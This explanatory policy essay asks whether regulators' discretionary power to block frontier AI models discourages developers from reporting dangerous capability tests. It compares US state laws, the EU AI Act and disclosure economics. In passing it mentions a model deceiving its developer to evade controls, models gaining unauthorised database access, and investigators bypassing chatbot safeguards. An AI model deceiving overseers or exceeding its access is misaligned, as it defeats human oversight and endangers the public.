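# Reporting Dangerous AI Capabilities to Regulators, and Whether Discretionary Licensing Suppresses It

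## Capability tests, regulators and the ways a finding can go unreported

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Their developers run dangerous capability evaluations, which test for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or attacking computer networks. Governments have started to ask for the results. California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's AI Act require large developers to disclose some of what they know about their models' risks. Some governments can also keep a model off the market or remove it later, through formal licensing or other means.

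A regulator's power to block a model may make it harder to get evidence that the model is dangerous. Regulators rely largely on evidence from the model's developer, and a developer that expects a block has a reason to produce less evidence or share less of it. Nobody has settled whether developers do so. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists some 400 open research questions, including whether AI companies will tell the government when they discover that their systems are dangerous. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI.

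### What a test measures, and who sees the result

According to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), testers usually define a behaviour that would be undesirable in a model, then try various ways to get the model to produce it.

In cybersecurity, a tester might give a model software with a known flaw and check whether it can find the flaw and then write code that exploits it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes a small comparison of this sort, which the company ran in 2026 after the US government forced its model Claude Fable 5 offline. An outside report had shown Fable 5 finding several flaws and, in one case, writing code to demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic tried the same problems on other models. Many less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration.

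Biology tests more often involve people. In an uplift trial, the tester gives novices a task related to making a pathogen, lets some of them use the model and the rest only ordinary tools, and compares the two groups. Anthropic ran uplift trials with novices on an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey of company policies by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI uses a similar comparison in its threshold for concern. A model reaches the "High" level in biology when it gives novices meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered.

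Whether a capability counts as dangerous therefore always depends on a baseline. Anderljung and colleagues hold that a capability is dangerous only if access to the model significantly raises the risk of harm compared with what people could do without it. The developer usually chooses that baseline. Anthropic chose the comparison that made Fable 5 look ordinary, at a time when it wanted the model back in service. The comparison may well be right, but it shows how much judgement goes into turning a raw result into what a regulator reads.

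The developer learns the result first because it has the model first. Training can take months, and Anderljung and colleagues recommend testing both during training and immediately after it, when nobody outside the company has to know the model exists. The developer also has unreleased versions, such as ones not trained to refuse harmful requests, as well as the logs and failed attempts. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) treats this information gap between industry and government as the main reason for asking developers to report.

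Outsiders do test models before release, but only with the developer's cooperation. Without it, they work on the finished product, and they are slow. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, bypassed the safeguards of four widely used chatbots in less than 12 hours of testing for each. The public learned of this on 18 November, as MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reported. The investigators tested safeguards rather than the underlying capability, and the agency accepted that it had run too few trials for statistical significance.

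### A low score can mean a weak test

The score on a capability test depends on how hard the tester tries. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may fail a test of harmful tasks even if it can do them. The same model does better with suitable tools, more computing time and careful instructions. Testers call drawing out what a model can do "elicitation", and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* warns that evaluations may significantly underestimate a model when the tester neglects it. OpenAI's policy treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do, since the methods keep improving. Seven of the twelve company policies that METR compared included a commitment to elicit capabilities fully.

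A high score on a capability test is stronger evidence than a low score. Completing a task shows that the model can do it, but if the model fails, it may be incapable or the tester may have stopped too early. A company can therefore produce reassuring evidence by testing less, without anyone lying.

### How a finding fails to arrive

A dangerous capability can stay unknown to a regulator in four ways:

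1. The developer does not run the test.
2. The developer runs it with little effort, and the model scores low.
3. The developer gets an alarming result and keeps it.
4. The developer reports the result in terms that make it sound milder than it is.

Barnett and Scher list minimal effort, missing tests and unreported key results among the things a government would have to prevent. Test avoidance means skipping a test or running it weakly, so no alarming result is produced. Under-reporting happens when a developer has such a result but withholds it from the regulator or softens it.

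A legal duty to report results works best against withholding, because several people have read the document and one of them may disclose it. The duty works less well against softening. A regulator can demand the raw scores and compare them with the summary, but a phrase like "limited uplift" is an opinion, which is hard to prove false. The duty does not cover skipped tests unless the law also requires those tests.

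The weak test is probably the worst case. The developer ran the test, reported everything it found, and used mild words because the result was mild. To address this, a law needs a standard for how much effort goes into testing and someone competent to apply it. The EU's Code of Practice, which accompanies the AI Act, partly meets this need by asking signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation and take steps to minimise under-elicitation. But a regulator will often be unable to tell from a thin report whether the company was evasive or overstretched. Kolt and colleagues note that developers may lack the resources to collect and report what a regulator wants, and that some misreporting will be inadvertent.

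They also write that a legal obligation to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. They make this point in one sentence, in a list of obstacles under the heading of legal liability, and give no example of it happening. If this is right, a duty that works against withholding results would lead some developers to conceal capabilities by avoiding rigorous tests instead, which it mostly does not prevent.

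### Three powers, and what a developer can predict

A government may have the power to receive information, to punish false or missing reports, and to stop a release. It can have any of these powers without the others, and much of the argument about reporting goes wrong because people treat them as a single power.

An early paper in the debate, by Anderljung and colleagues in 2023, treated reporting and licensing separately. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper proposed reporting requirements to give regulators visibility, then discussed two ways of making developers comply with safety standards: an authority that penalises violations afterwards, and a licence that a developer must hold beforehand. Licensing was already under discussion. The US Senate had held a hearing on rules for AI in May 2023, and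 the head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, had called for a licensing regime. The paper reserved licences for the highest-risk activities and warned that requiring them for the models of the time could burden developers excessively. Among the dangers of hasty regulation, it discussed rules that harden too early, obstacles to safety research and capture of the regulator by industry, but not less candid reporting.

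President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to tell the federal government about their training activities, who held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses. Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that the order's legal basis was a Cold War statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. While the order was in force, Kolt and colleagues proposed a reporting system with safe harbours, which protect participants from legal liability for taking part, and legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

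Licensing here means any regime in which a developer needs the government's permission to release a model or keep it available, whatever the law calls it. Under rule-based licensing, a developer can better predict the government's decision before it reports than under discretionary licensing.

Anderljung and colleagues had a rule-based licence in mind. The regulator would grant it, and leave it in place, as long as the developer showed that it met specified safety standards. They sketched how the standards might tie restrictions to risk. A model with no severe risk would need no extra restrictions. One with some severe risks and some safe uses could be released with guardrails, such as identity checks on customers. A model with severe risks that nobody could mitigate would not be released. Under such a scheme, a developer could work out the consequences of a test result before reporting it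 to the regulator.

Under discretionary licensing, officials decide case by case and are not bound by published criteria. The same finding might bring no reaction, a request for stronger safeguards or a ban. The letter in which the US government ordered the suspension of foreign access to Fable 5 in June 2026 contained no specific details of its security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Hess (2026) wrote in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that in late July the planned framework for reviewing new models still left open how a review would run, what counted as a frontier model and whether the scheme was really voluntary.

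Predictable rules can still be strict. A developer whose model lands just above a published threshold knows exactly what it stands to lose, which gives it a clear reason to test a little less thoroughly. Real regimes also combine fixed rules with discretion. Officials must use judgment to apply any standard that contains the word "severe" or "sufficient", and they must use more of it when the tests are less mature.

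### The two rival claims

A developer that thoroughly tests a new model for hacking ability may get an alarming result, which it must then report, and an official may respond by doing nothing or by stopping the launch. If the test is half-hearted, it will probably find little, and the developer can truthfully report that. Outsiders will struggle to show that the test was inadequate until someone finds the ability in the released model. Testing can weaken without anyone deciding to hide anything, as the budget for alarming tests shrinks a little each year and the people who run them learn which results their managers dread. The company that tests most thoroughly also runs the greatest risk of a ban, and its competitors notice. Discretion makes this worse because even an official who sincerely wants candid reports cannot promise to treat them leniently when no rule binds his superiors or his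 successor.

One of the strongest forms of the claim that discretionary licensing suppresses reporting circulated in June 2026. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export* suggested, as one interpretation, that the government was punishing Anthropic for alerting it to the dangers of its models. The author called the post low-confidence, and it cites no change in what any developer reported.

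The opposing claim is that a licensor gets more honest reports because it has more to take away. Under a bare reporting duty, a dishonest developer risks a fine, which may be small compared with the revenue from a frontier model. A licensor can keep the model off the market altogether. It can also refuse to decide until it has seen enough evidence, so a missing test or a thin report delays the launch immediately, whereas under a reporting duty a silent developer faces no penalty until somebody proves a violation. The developer will also need the same officials to believe it when it seeks approval for its next model. Anderljung and colleagues make a modest version of this argument when they say that power over model development could improve what regulators can see. Kolt and colleagues expect sanctions for misreporting to push companies into building proper reporting processes, but this would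 hold even if the regulator had no power to stop a release. Neither paper presents data to support its reasoning.

Much of the disagreement is about why a developer would lose its permission. Developers have reason to be candid if the licensor blocks models because something was concealed, but reason to hold back if it blocks them because of what an honest report contained. An official with discretion can do either, and the developer has to guess which. The threat of punishment also deters concealment only as far as officials can detect it, and they are far more likely to detect a withheld document than a lazy test. Both claims could therefore be true, since developers under a licensor might run fewer serious tests but report them more fully.

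### What would tell them apart

Suppose a government blocks a model because of its developer's own report. If developers under that government then drop categories of test, spend less on testing or disclose less detail, while developers elsewhere do not, that would be evidence that discretionary licensing suppresses reporting. It would also be evidence of suppression if outside testers increasingly found capabilities that the developers' reports had missed. There would be evidence against suppression if developers who need permission reported earlier and in more detail than those who only have to notify the regulator, and if independent retests agreed with their reports.

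The share of confirmed dangerous capabilities that developers had already reported would be a better measure of their candor than the number of alarming reports. That number should rise as models become more capable, whether or not developers are candid. But the share covers only capabilities that somebody eventually found, so it misses the best-hidden ones.

Skipped tests leave no record, weak tests leave one that looks reassuring, and some reports go to governments in confidence. The number of companies is also very small. METR found twelve with a published safety policy at the end of 2025, so any before-and-after comparison rests on a few cases from a period when the models, laws and politics were all changing. Much of the usable evidence therefore comes from outside AI, including industries such as aviation, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, where companies have for decades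 needed a regulator's permission and had to report to the same regulator.

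## What current and proposed laws require developers to report

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, but none requires developers to give the state detailed results from their dangerous capability tests. The European Union expects detailed results from companies that have signed its Code of Practice, and the institution that receives them can also restrict a model. From October 2023 to January 2025, the US federal government had a rudimentary version of a similar reporting requirement, but it gave the government no power to stop a release.

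### Incidents, summaries and test results

A duty to report incidents begins when something goes wrong. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
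- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its own developer to get round the developer's controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

New York and Illinois use the same list, under which a test result will almost never count as an incident. Suppose an uplift trial showed that novices could get most of the way to making a pathogen with a model's help. The developer would have no incident to report, because the trial hurt nobody. Stolen weights don't count either unless someone dies or is injured as a result. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, notes that models have already gained unauthorised access to external databases. A break-in of that kind would probably fall outside the list too, unless the model deceived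 its developer in the process or a catastrophic risk materialised.

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a summary of its tests before or when it deploys a new model. The state can read the summary when everyone else does, and the developer chooses the wording.

When developers must hand over test results, officials get more direct evidence, such as scores, sample transcripts and details of how hard the testers tried, which they can compare with the developer's own description.

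The difference affects when the state learns of a dangerous capability. A developer might discover in March that an unreleased model is very good at attacking computer networks, then release it in September with safeguards. SB 53 does not require the developer to report the discovery when it happens. If the developer uses the model internally and has assessed the catastrophic risk of doing so, it must send the state a summary of that assessment, normally within three months. Otherwise, California may first learn of the finding in September, from the company's website.

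### Who the state laws cover, and for which risks

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the governor signed its last amendment on 27 March 2026. Illinois followed in July 2026 with the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

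All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A smaller frontier developer must still publish basic facts about its model and report incidents. But the penalty clauses in California and New York cover only large developers, so a smaller one that fails to report faces no fine under either act.

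It is unclear how many companies this covers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, concluded that the California law would in practice cover xAI and OpenAI. It used estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 put only three models above 10²⁶ operations: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff published by METR, also names Google and Anthropic among the developers that California and EU law govern. Its list is probably more accurate, because outside estimates of training compute can easily miss a model, and SB 53 also covers a developer that has begun training a model and intends to pass the threshold.

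The summaries concern "catastrophic risk". All three laws define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight.

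The cyber part of the definition covers a model that attacks a network on its own, but seems to exclude one that makes a human hacker far more effective. Much of what a cybersecurity test measures is how well a model can help a human hacker. The EU's Code of Practice simply lists "cyber offense" among the risks that a developer must assess.

The state laws' definition also excludes information that anyone could get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, which is the laws' term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model. A developer can therefore rely on this exclusion by showing that the information is available in textbooks or on websites, but not by showing that rival models give the same answers, which was the comparison Anthropic made when it defended Fable 5.

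### What a large developer owes California

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework", their written rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the use of outside evaluators and the security of model weights. The law doesn't set the thresholds or specify any test.

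The summary that accompanies a new model covers the developer's risk assessments under its framework, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card containing this information meets the requirement. The developer may redact the published version to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

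The law therefore requires a dangerous capability test only if the company's framework promises one. The state can fine a developer that commits to an uplift trial in biology and then skips it, but a developer that promised only to "consider appropriate evaluations" has probably not violated its framework by skipping one. A developer can also rewrite its framework later if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Singer and colleagues call this "trust but verify", and they list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. Until then, a cautious lawyer has good reason to advise a company to promise less.

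SB 53 partly addresses softened language by prohibiting developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. The ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, which would cover most optimistic readings of an ambiguous test result.

The only routine risk assessments that go directly to the state concern internal use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it specifies, a developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. A developer that made no assessment has no summary to send. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, late amendments replaced public disclosure of these assessments with confidential summaries and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

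The $1 million penalty is the maximum for each violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for counting as large, that is 0.2% of revenue.

The Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews incident reports and publishes anonymised totals once a year, but it cannot stop a release. If developers withhold information because regulators have discretionary power over releases, they should find it easy to report honestly to this office.

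State law exempts the reports from public records requests, but the office or the Attorney General may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, other state agencies or the federal government. They must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security before they do so. SB 53 doesn't limit what a federal agency may do with a report it receives. This matters more now than when the law passed in September 2025. In June 2026 the federal government suspended foreign access to Fable 5, using an export control directive that also covered Anthropic's Mythos model, as CSIS recounts. A developer deciding how much to write in a report to California now has to consider that federal agencies might read it.

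SB 53 also bars developers from retaliating against an employee responsible for managing critical safety risks who tells the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger. Late amendments removed contractors from this protection. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These rules make an alarming test result harder to hide. They help much less when nobody ran the test, although an employee could still report that the company violated its framework by skipping it.

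### New York's register and Illinois' auditors

New York's act copies most of SB 53, but requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. California allows 15 days from discovery. Both states require developers to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

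The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. That office may share incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies at its discretion. The sharing clause in SB 53 mentions only incident reports and reports from employees, so a New York developer has somewhat more reason to worry about who sees its risk assessments.

New York also requires large developers to register. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. The penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. The act gives the office no power to refuse a statement because the model is dangerous. If the legislature added that power, the rule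 would be closer to licensing.

However, the office can ask for more information without a new statute, because the act lets it make rules and consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. These could in principle include a duty to hand over test results, though the act's examples concern follow-up information on incidents, sharing plans and the frameworks themselves.

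Illinois' main addition is an annual independent audit. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and its payment may not depend on the outcome. It checks whether the developer complied with the law's requirements on frameworks, publication and internal-use summaries, and it can see unredacted versions of the published documents and any other material reasonably necessary for the work. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists what the audit report must address, including material deviations and the developer's internal controls. The audit could therefore reveal that a developer skipped a test it had promised to run.

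The state sees less than the auditor because the developer sends the Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security the same redacted audit report it publishes. Even if those officials ask for access, the act allows the redactions. The audit also measures compliance with the developer's own framework, so it can't do much about a framework that requires little.

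The enrolled text of the Illinois law sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, the same as New York's, although CSIS gives it as 15 days. The law applies from January 2027, and its framework and audit duties begin in January 2028. Developers can be penalised for failing to get the audit, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Carahsoft, a technology vendor that summarises state rules for government buyers, says the maximum fines are the same as New York's.

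### What the EU receives, and what it can do

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower. It places safety duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, unless the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, grants a waiver. The office can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to these duties. CSIS counted about fifteen models between the EU and US thresholds in May 2026.

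The Act requires developers, in broad terms, to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Code of Practice turns these duties into specific measures. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta declined, so it must show compliance another way. According to the Commission guidelines that Kodama and Chen quote, a company outside the Code may face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how it works.

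A signatory's most important report is the Safety and Security Model Report. The Code requires the company to give it to the AI Office by the time it puts the model on the EU market, though the company can sometimes get a short extension if it supplies an interim version. The report describes the risk assessment and the evaluation results. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the Office can interpret the results for itself. The company may not redact the Office's copy unless national security law requires it. No American law now in force requires nearly this much disclosure.

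The Code also aims to prevent poor testing. Evaluators should have enough computing power, staff and documentation and, where appropriate, a version of the model with minimal safeguards. The Code recommends giving them at least twenty business days with the model before release. Signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators, though CSIS notes exceptions for a model similar to one already considered safe enough and for a developer that cannot find adequate experts.

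A signatory's deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Theft of model weights counts as a serious breach even if nobody is hurt. Until the incident is resolved, the signatory sends an update at least every four weeks.

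The AI Act doesn't require developers to get approval before releasing a model, but Article 93 lets the Commission ask them to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it "where necessary and appropriate". A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million. Enforcement of the rules for these models began in August 2026.

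Article 93 gives the Commission a good deal of discretion. It ties a request for extra safeguards to a "serious and substantiated concern" arising from a Commission evaluation, but attaches no such condition to withdrawal. The AI Office may first open a structured dialogue with the developer, and if the developer offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. That might reassure a developer, but it couldn't tell from the article which test results would lead to its model being withdrawn from the European market.

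The EU therefore combines the most detailed reporting duty with a largely discretionary power to remove the product. Among jurisdictions with laws in force, suppression of reports would be most likely to appear there. The EU also has the strongest means of countering suppression, because the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a company for supplying incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request.

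| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Applies from** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| **Who is covered** | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | Models from 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the AI Office |
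| **Test results and risk assessments** | Published summary by release | Published summary by release | Published, machine-readable summary by release; annual audit | Model Report with results and samples, sent to the AI Office by release |
| **Internal use** | Summary every three months, or on a schedule the developer specifies | Summary every three months, or on a schedule the office agrees | Summary every three months, or on a schedule the agency agrees | No equivalent periodic summary |
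| **Incidents** | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| **Who receives reports** | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; incident reports also go to the Attorney General | AI Office |
| **Who else can see them** | Exempt from public records law; incident reports may go to state bodies and the federal government | Exempt from public records law; incident reports and internal-use summaries may go to other government bodies | Exempt from public records law; incident reports may go to state bodies and the federal government | Confidential under the AI Act; signatories publish summaries where safety requires it |
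| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Can the recipient stop a release?** | No | No, though developers must file a disclosure statement | No | Yes: the Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall |

### The first federal duty, 2023 to 2025

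President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 went further than any current state law by requiring developers to report red-team results. Its legal basis, the Defense Production Act, includes a provision that lets the president collect information from companies to study the industries that national defence depends on. The government could send a developer a mandatory survey and prosecute it for wilfully refusing to answer. The provision protects confidential answers unless the president finds that secrecy would harm national defence. It does not let the government block a product.

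The order's reporting clause, like the state laws, didn't itself oblige a developer to run any particular test.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed making the reporting quarterly. A company would have had to tell the bureau if it was training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or planned to within six months. The requirement would also have applied to very large computing clusters. The bureau would then have sent questions on topics such as training, security and red-team results, and the company would have had 30 days to answer.

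The bureau also administers export controls on commercial technology. The proposal did not make a model's release depend on a company's answers, but the agency that received reports of dangerous capabilities would also have been the one restricting exports of dangerous technology. A separate legal basis for reporting doesn't help much if the same officials hold both powers. This worry was fairly remote in 2024, but it became concrete when the government later used an export control directive against Anthropic.

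The order was revoked in January 2025, before the proposal became a final rule, and the proposal lost its basis. Most state bills nevertheless use a compute threshold of 10²⁶, which CSIS traces back to the order.

### Proposals before Congress and the states

Since then the federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements to see models before release, including the framework in Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. The White House has also pressed for a national law with light requirements that would displace state AI laws. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body.

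Federal law could take over incident reporting without preempting state law. California's emergency office may designate a federal rule that is at least as strict as the state's, and a developer that chooses to follow the federal rule is then treated as complying with California's. The developer does not have to send California a copy of its report. New York has a similar provision but requires a copy at the same time as the federal authorities receive the report. If Congress assigned the reports to an agency that can also block models, a developer that had been reporting to a state office without that power could end up reporting to that agency instead.

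Several states have their own bills. Massachusetts' S. 2630 largely follows California, while Michigan's H.B. 4668 would require outside audits but let developers decide whether and how to report incidents, according to CSIS. The Michigan combination is odd, though perhaps less so if test avoidance is a bigger concern than incidents.

The proposals in Congress in 2026 included the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act and two bills with "reporting" in their titles. One of these, H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, would place obligations on large frontier developers. Digital Policy Alert's *Testing requirement in Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting* (2026) classes the bill as a testing requirement and lists it as under deliberation, with no step recorded after its introduction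 in the House on 23 July 2026. A federal duty to test would directly address test avoidance by developers.

The other is Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, which is the most relevant to whether developers report what they find. It would require developers to notify the government of dangerous capabilities, as well as incidents, within seven days. The developer in the earlier example, which learned in March that its model could attack networks, would have to tell the government in March instead of publishing a summary in September. Officials would then have about six months to react before the release. Early notice is meant to give them that time, but a government with discretionary power could also use it to decide to stop the model. A company that feared this reaction could still put off the test.

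## What economic models predict about reporting to a regulator

Economists have studied a problem similar to the developer's since the early 1980s. A seller knows something about its product that buyers don't, and can either prove it or keep quiet. Much of the reasoning still applies with a regulator in place of the buyer and a developer seeking permission to release a model. The reasoning assumes that the developer can hide a result but cannot fake one, so it mostly doesn't cover softened wording like "limited uplift".

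### Why keeping quiet can backfire

Suppose a regulator sorts models into five equally common levels of danger, with 5 the worst. Every developer has tested its model and can prove the model's level at no cost, but no law requires it to. If a developer discloses the level, the regulator restricts the model accordingly. If a developer stays silent, the regulator treats its model as having the average level of all undisclosed models.

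When all developers are silent, their average level is 3. Developers at levels 1 and 2 can get lighter treatment by disclosing, so they do. The average among those still silent rises to 4, so level 3 discloses too. The average then rises to 4.5, so level 4 discloses. Only level 5 remains silent, so the regulator knows that a silent developer is at level 5.

Economists call this unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each described it in 1981. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), their result holds when the sender can prove any true claim. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart on which one model costs less over its lifetime. A sceptical buyer asks why the salesman chose that chart.

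With full unravelling, the regulator learns everything without a reporting duty or a fine. But it needs the power to restrict models, because developers that could stay silent without being restricted would gain nothing by disclosing. This is probably the best theoretical support for the claim that a licensor gets more honest reports.

However, disclosure is incomplete if it is costly, as *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) notes in a summary of work from the early 1980s. Suppose proving its level is as bad for a developer as 0.6 of a level of extra restriction. A developer at level 3 still gains by disclosing, because it moves from 4 to 3. A developer at level 4 would gain only half a level, so it stays silent, as does one at level 5.

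AI developers face costs of this kind. For example, a detailed report could expose trade secrets. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) treats many such obstacles as a single cost that only the firm observes. A regulator then can't tell whether a developer is silent because its model is dangerous or because a report would expose a valuable trade secret.

### When the regulator cannot tell who has tested

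A developer may also be silent because it never ran the test and has nothing to disclose. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why company managers hold back information such as earnings forecasts. In its model, an outsider can't tell whether a manager has no information or is hiding it.

Suppose five of ten developers have no test result, and their models have an average danger level of 3. The other five have tested, and their models are at levels 1 to 5, one at each level. If the developers at levels 4 and 5 stay silent, the silent group has seven members and an average level of (15 + 4 + 5) / 7, or about 3.4. The developer at level 3 still prefers to disclose, but the developer at level 4 is better off being treated as a 3.4 than as a 4. Unravelling stops there, and the regulator cannot tell the two most dangerous tested models from the untested ones.

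Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, give the general formula. The level that the regulator should infer from silence is

s × (average level of untested models) + (1 − s) × (average level of hidden results),

where s is the share of silent developers that really have no result. Here s is 5/7, and the formula gives 5/7 × 3 + 2/7 × 4.5, which is again about 3.4. The regulator is too lenient with the developers that are hiding something and slightly too harsh with those that don't know.

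Hiding a result is harder when fewer developers are untested. If only one developer in ten were untested, the regulator would assume that a silent developer's model was at about level 4.3 on average, so a developer at level 4 would disclose. In this example, a developer at level 4 can hide only if at least a sixth of developers are untested. A developer at level 5 gains from silence however small the untested group is, so the excuse "we didn't test for that" still works for the most dangerous models after it has stopped working for the others.

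A regulator can respond by requiring the test and checking that each developer ran it. If a developer then stayed silent, the regulator could again infer that the result was bad. Polinsky and Shavell doubt that a private auditor could certify that a company has no information about a risk, but they note that the state can compel testimony and demand documents.

A regulator could also treat every silent developer as level 5, which amounts to a rule of "no evidence, no release". A developer that hasn't tested its model would then improve its position by two levels on average by running the test and disclosing the result. The rule would also block harmless models that haven't been tested, and the regulator would need to recognise weak tests.

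### When a developer reports a bad result

Where the law requires a report, whether the penalty for withholding it works depends on four quantities:

- R, the developer's expected loss if it reports, including safeguards, delay and the chance of a ban
- p, the chance that the regulator discovers a concealed result
- F, the fine for concealing it
- D, whatever else the developer loses on discovery, such as the restriction it was trying to avoid

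A developer that reports loses R. If it conceals the result, it loses nothing when nobody finds out and F + D when somebody does, so its expected loss is p(F + D). A developer that cares only about expected money will report if

R ≤ p(F + D).

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) derives a condition of the same form for people who report their own offences.

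Suppose p is 0.2 and discovery leads to the same restriction as a report, so D = R. The condition becomes R ≤ 0.2F + 0.2R, which simplifies to F ≥ 4R. If the developer knows that a report will require it to spend 20 on safeguards, a fine of 80 is enough to make it report. If a report brings a 50% chance of losing a release worth 100, then R is 50 and the fine has to be 200.

A licensor may not need the fine. Suppose a developer caught concealing a result would also lose other licences worth 300. D is then 350, and the expected loss from concealment is 0.2 × 350 = 70, which is more than 50. This example illustrates the opposing claim from the licensing debate, but the threat to the other licences is enough only if the probability of detection, p, is at least one in seven. If p were 0.05, the regulator would still need a fine of 650.

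Concealment can also be profitable because the developer keeps whatever revenue it earns before anyone discovers the result. In the example without other licences, if a year of sales before discovery earns the developer half of what the release was worth, D falls from 50 to 25 and the necessary fine rises from 200 to 225.

Real fines look small by this measure. With p at 0.2 and D equal to R, California's maximum fine of $1 million would outweigh a loss from reporting of up to $250,000. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine is $600 million, which would outweigh a loss of up to $150 million. Most of a developer's loss from reporting to California would come from what federal agencies or the public did with the information.

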